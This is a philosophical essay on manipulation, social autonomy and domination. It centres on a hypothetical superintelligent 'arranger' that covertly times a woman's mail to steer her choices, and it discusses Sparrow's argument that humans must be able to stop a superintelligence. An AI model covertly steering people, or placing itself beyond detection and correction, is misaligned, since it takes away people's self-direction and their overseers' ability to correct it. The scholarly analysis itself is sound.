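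A person is more subject to another's will the more strongly she repudiates the other's intention, the more the influence raises the probability of the act, and the more specific the intended act is. Someone who gets you to stay in your room controls you more than someone who gets you to stay in the country. The perfect arranger aims specifically at Mara's resignation and makes it certain, so she is very much subject to its will if she strongly repudiates the plan. An arranger that only wanted her to find work she enjoyed, and would have been as pleased if she had taken up painting, would control her less.

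Garnett's account helps with the case of the wife who times her request to move to the coast. Accounts based on another agent's plan could hardly distinguish her from the arranger. After forty years of marriage, her husband may not mind that she chose her moment, in which case he is not subject to her will. If he does mind, Garnett can say that he lacked some freedom and still blame him fully for helping her cheat her sister, because responsibility doesn't require social autonomy.

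Parents and teachers also plan what children will become, so Garnett has to explain why educated adults are not all unfree. He compares two imaginary schools. Indoctrination High teaches its pupils rigid doctrines that they will probably never question, while Enlightened College teaches its pupils to criticise whatever they learn. The teachers at Indoctrination High intend their pupils to hold particular beliefs and make this almost certain, whereas those at Enlightened College want their pupils to believe whatever is true and can't predict what they will conclude.

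Ordinary manipulators have to make people's minds rigid to control them for years. But Diana can give Ernie an open mind and predict how he will use it, so Garnett thinks Ernie has as little social autonomy as a graduate of Indoctrination High. An arranger that picked Mara's childhood experiences could likewise bring her up to question everything, as Haji and Cuypers would want, and still subject her to its will by aiming to produce the particular adult she became.

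Garnett recommends a "two-line response" to manipulation arguments, which combines a hard line on responsibility with a soft line on freedom. Ernie can fairly be blamed even if he is not fully free. This makes the hard line easier to accept, since a compatibilist can admit that something is wrong with Ernie's situation. The response doesn't explain why anyone would excuse Plum in the case of the machine that nobody designed, where he isn't subject to anyone else's will, but it fits Feltz's result with the brain tumour.

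On this account, people's freedom depends on which influences they mind. A proud man who hates advice is subject to his friend's will whenever she talks him into something. An easygoing woman could let a superintelligence steer her through life without losing any social autonomy, provided nobody made her easygoing. Some readers will still think she has lost something.

### A kind master

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains what she might have lost. Pettit works in the republican tradition of political philosophy, which contrasts free citizens with slaves who depend on a master's goodwill. He holds that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the interferer can choose it at will and nothing forces him to respect what the other person judges to be in her interests.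 The laws of a good democracy interfere with citizens without dominating them, because citizens can contest the laws.

Sparrow (2023) applies this to superintelligence in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets, since they run and play only as long as their owners let them. People in that position have reason to flatter whoever has power over them, whereas Pettit thinks free citizens can look one another in the eye. Bergmann thinks that God's goodness can make far-reaching control appropriate, but Sparrow thinks that a master, however good, is still not an equal.

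On this view, the arranger dominates Mara even if it never arranges anything, because it controls her post and could delay or destroy the letter whenever it liked. In Frankfurt's example, Black dominates Jones without ever interfering or giving him an excuse, so whether someone is dominated is a very different question from whether they are to blame. Domination also doesn't depend on whether anyone's choices are determined.

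Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then carries out their decisions, like a government's executive branch. He argues that to be free, people must also be able to stop it when its reasons don't convince them, as citizens can in the end overthrow a government. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any such attempt. A guarantee that the AI will never want to harm people would not make them free, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. Only an AI that could not act against human interests would leave people free. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such limits would really be an agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if they included a mistaken idea of what is good for people. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should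 reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

A critic can reply that if the mere capacity to interfere counts as domination, everyone is already dominated. The army of any republic could seize power if enough soldiers wanted to, and the laws against it work largely because too few do. If a republican counts soldiers' loyalty as a check on power, it is hard to see why a machine's settled motives could never count, especially if its design rules out other motives.

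This seems the best reply to the claim that an unused power to arrange must make people unfree, but it doesn't show that the arranger leaves them free. A general who plans a coup needs thousands of other people to go along with it. A single superintelligence could act without anyone else's agreement if it changed its mind, or if its makers had misunderstood it from the start. Its good motives therefore protect Mara the way a loyal army protects a republic only if someone outside the superintelligence can detect and correct a failure.

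### Whether the planner may blame

A planner also seems to have less right than others to complain about what it planned. Todd used this in 2012 to argue for incompatibilism. Suppose God has written every detail of a deterministic world's history, including a murder that Ernie commits for selfish reasons while meeting every compatibilist condition for responsibility. It seems absurd for God to blame Ernie for doing exactly what God wrote. Todd thinks the best explanation is that incompatibilism is true, and so Ernie isn't to blame at all.

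Compatibilists will want to say instead that Ernie is to blame but God lacks the moral standing to blame him, just as a liar may lack the standing to condemn someone else's lies. Todd answers that involvement in another person's wrongdoing removes standing only if the involvement was itself wrong or made the other person less free. God does nothing wrong in this story, because the murder is part of the best possible history, and compatibilists can't say that God's plan made Ernie less free.

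King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, points out that if Ernie were innocent, it would be wrong for anyone to blame him, yet it is especially odd for God to do so. King compares this to the case of Linus, who is trying to lose weight. Charlie, who knows how much Linus loves sweets, takes him to a restaurant next to a wonderful ice cream shop, and Linus gives in. Linus's family can blame him if he had promised them to diet, but it would be galling for Charlie to scold him, even if Charlie did nothing wrong in choosing the restaurant. It would be just as galling if Linus's choice were undetermined, so determinism cannot explain why. McKenna, in *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument*, likewise appeals to the manipulator's intention to cause wrongdoing, and Matheson defends compatibilists against Todd in *Manipulators and Moral Standing* (2019).

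Todd later argued in *Does God have the moral standing to blame?* that being involved in someone's wrongdoing without being at fault does not remove the standing to blame them. In his example, Jonas is a Nazi commander who secretly opposes the regime. To keep his cover, he has to send a guard to check a fence, so he picks the man he thinks most likely to let escaping prisoners go. The guard raises the alarm, and the prisoners die. Jonas can still condemn the guard, but a convinced Nazi who gave the same order could not. Todd infers that involvement matters only when it shows that the person blaming isn't committed to the values the wrongdoer violated. A God who hates lies could include some in the best possible history and still hate them. Todd therefore thinks compatibilists should accept that God could blame the liars, and that anyone who cannot accept this should give up compatibilism.

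In *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame*, Capes changes the story. Jonas now needs the prisoner captured to keep his cover, so he picks the guard least likely to show mercy and threatens him with execution if he disobeys. Jonas hates the regime as much as before, but it would be disingenuous for him to condemn an act he did everything he could to bring about. Capes explains that blame expresses opposition to a particular act. Someone who wanted that act to happen, all things considered, and worked to bring it about cannot oppose it in good faith, even if he disapproves of such acts in general. This explanation is more convincing than Todd's, because Jonas has the same values in both stories but has standing to blame in only one. It also lets compatibilists say that God could not blame Ernie, although Ernie's neighbours could.

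So an arranger that times the news to get Mara to leak the file can't blame her in good faith, but her client can. If the arranger had delivered the news at a convenient time, foreseeing the leak but not wanting it, it might have kept its standing to blame her. Capes says the same of a parent who makes his children attend a family gathering, knowing that they will probably behave badly.

### What would restore the freedom

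Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, suggests in *Free to Optimize* (2009) that people might also want a powerful helper to leave them some control over their future. He imagines an AI whose goal is for you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. If it had predicted that you would earn nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to the total. Another AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, and you finish with $1,999,750. It gives you 4,000 times as much as the first but controls your future less, because every dollar you earn adds a dollar to the result.

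Mara's arranger is like the AI that gives $250. If she had been a little more attached to the law, it would have looked for another evening. A reader suggested judging such cases by what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard, not by which algorithm it used. On this view, Mara steers her own life only if a change in her would have changed the outcome.

Yudkowsky suggests a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes, and no "meddling gods" beyond that. People know that gravity doesn't adjust itself to individuals, so instead of praying to it to spare an aeroplane, they learn how it works and build accordingly. He compares this to courts following precedent, which lets people plan around the law even when a fresh decision might be better.

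The table compares this remedy with telling Mara about the arrangement, asking for her consent and giving her a veto.

| Remedy | Freedom from a foreign will (Garnett) | Freedom from domination (Pettit) | Outcome depends on her decisions (Yudkowsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling her | Only if she would accept the arrangement | No | No, if the arranger allows for her reaction |
| Asking her consent | Yes, if nobody arranged her consent | Only if the arranger can't act without it | Only in that she decides whether to accept |
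| Letting her veto arrangements | Yes, if she knows the plan and freely lets it stand | Yes, if she can enforce the veto | Yes for what she blocks, no for what she lets through |
| General rules | Mostly, since nobody aims at her particular act | Only if the arranger can't change the rules at will | Yes, if nobody chose the rules for their effect on her |

Telling her about the arrangement achieves the least. Garnett's condition already depends on what she would think if she knew, so disclosure only lets her find out whether she was subject to the arranger's will. It is useful mainly because she can't consent to or veto an arrangement she doesn't know about.

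Consent does more, as the smoker's hypnotist shows, but an arranger could choose when to ask for it. Suppose Mara would agree to the arrangement on only five evenings out of 100. If the arranger knows which, it can always get her consent. She would be safer if someone drew three evenings at random and the arranger needed a yes on at least two. If her answer depends only on the evening, the arranger would get her consent about 0.6% of the time, compared with 97% for a Mara who would agree on 90 evenings. Unlike asking once at a well-chosen moment, this procedure distinguishes a settled wish from an unusual mood.

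A veto comes closest to what Pettit and Sparrow want, because it lets Mara contest the arranger's decisions. But if the arranger could ignore her veto, she would still be a pet whose owner happened to listen. An arranger with thousands of ways to reach the same result could also propose only those she would not veto. Mara therefore needs a right to refuse all arrangements as well as individual ones.

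Suppose the superintelligence follows a general rule, such as sending out every letter on the day it reaches the sorting office. It then doesn't aim at Mara's resignation, and outsiders can check whether it kept to the rule more easily than whether it was indifferent to her decision. But it could also arrange her resignation through its choice of rule. If it knew what Mara would do under each of 100 delivery rules, it could pick one of the five that led her to resign.

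A rule that applies to many people is much harder to misuse in this way. Suppose the superintelligence wants a particular act from each of ten people, and 5% of the possible rules would lead any given person to do it, independently of the others. Only about one rule in ten trillion would produce all ten acts. The superintelligence could still choose a rule for its effect on one person and ignore the other nine, or for its effect on a population's average behavior, so somebody else would need a say in which rules it adopts.

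One reader worried that rules good enough to improve people's lives would be so complicated that they amounted to rule by an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that rules don't have to be simple in any absolute sense, only predictable to the people who live under them. Judges reason in complicated ways, but other people can often predict their decisions because they think in similar ways. A superintelligence would be harder to predict, so if it also interpreted the rules, Mara might be no better able to plan her life than before.
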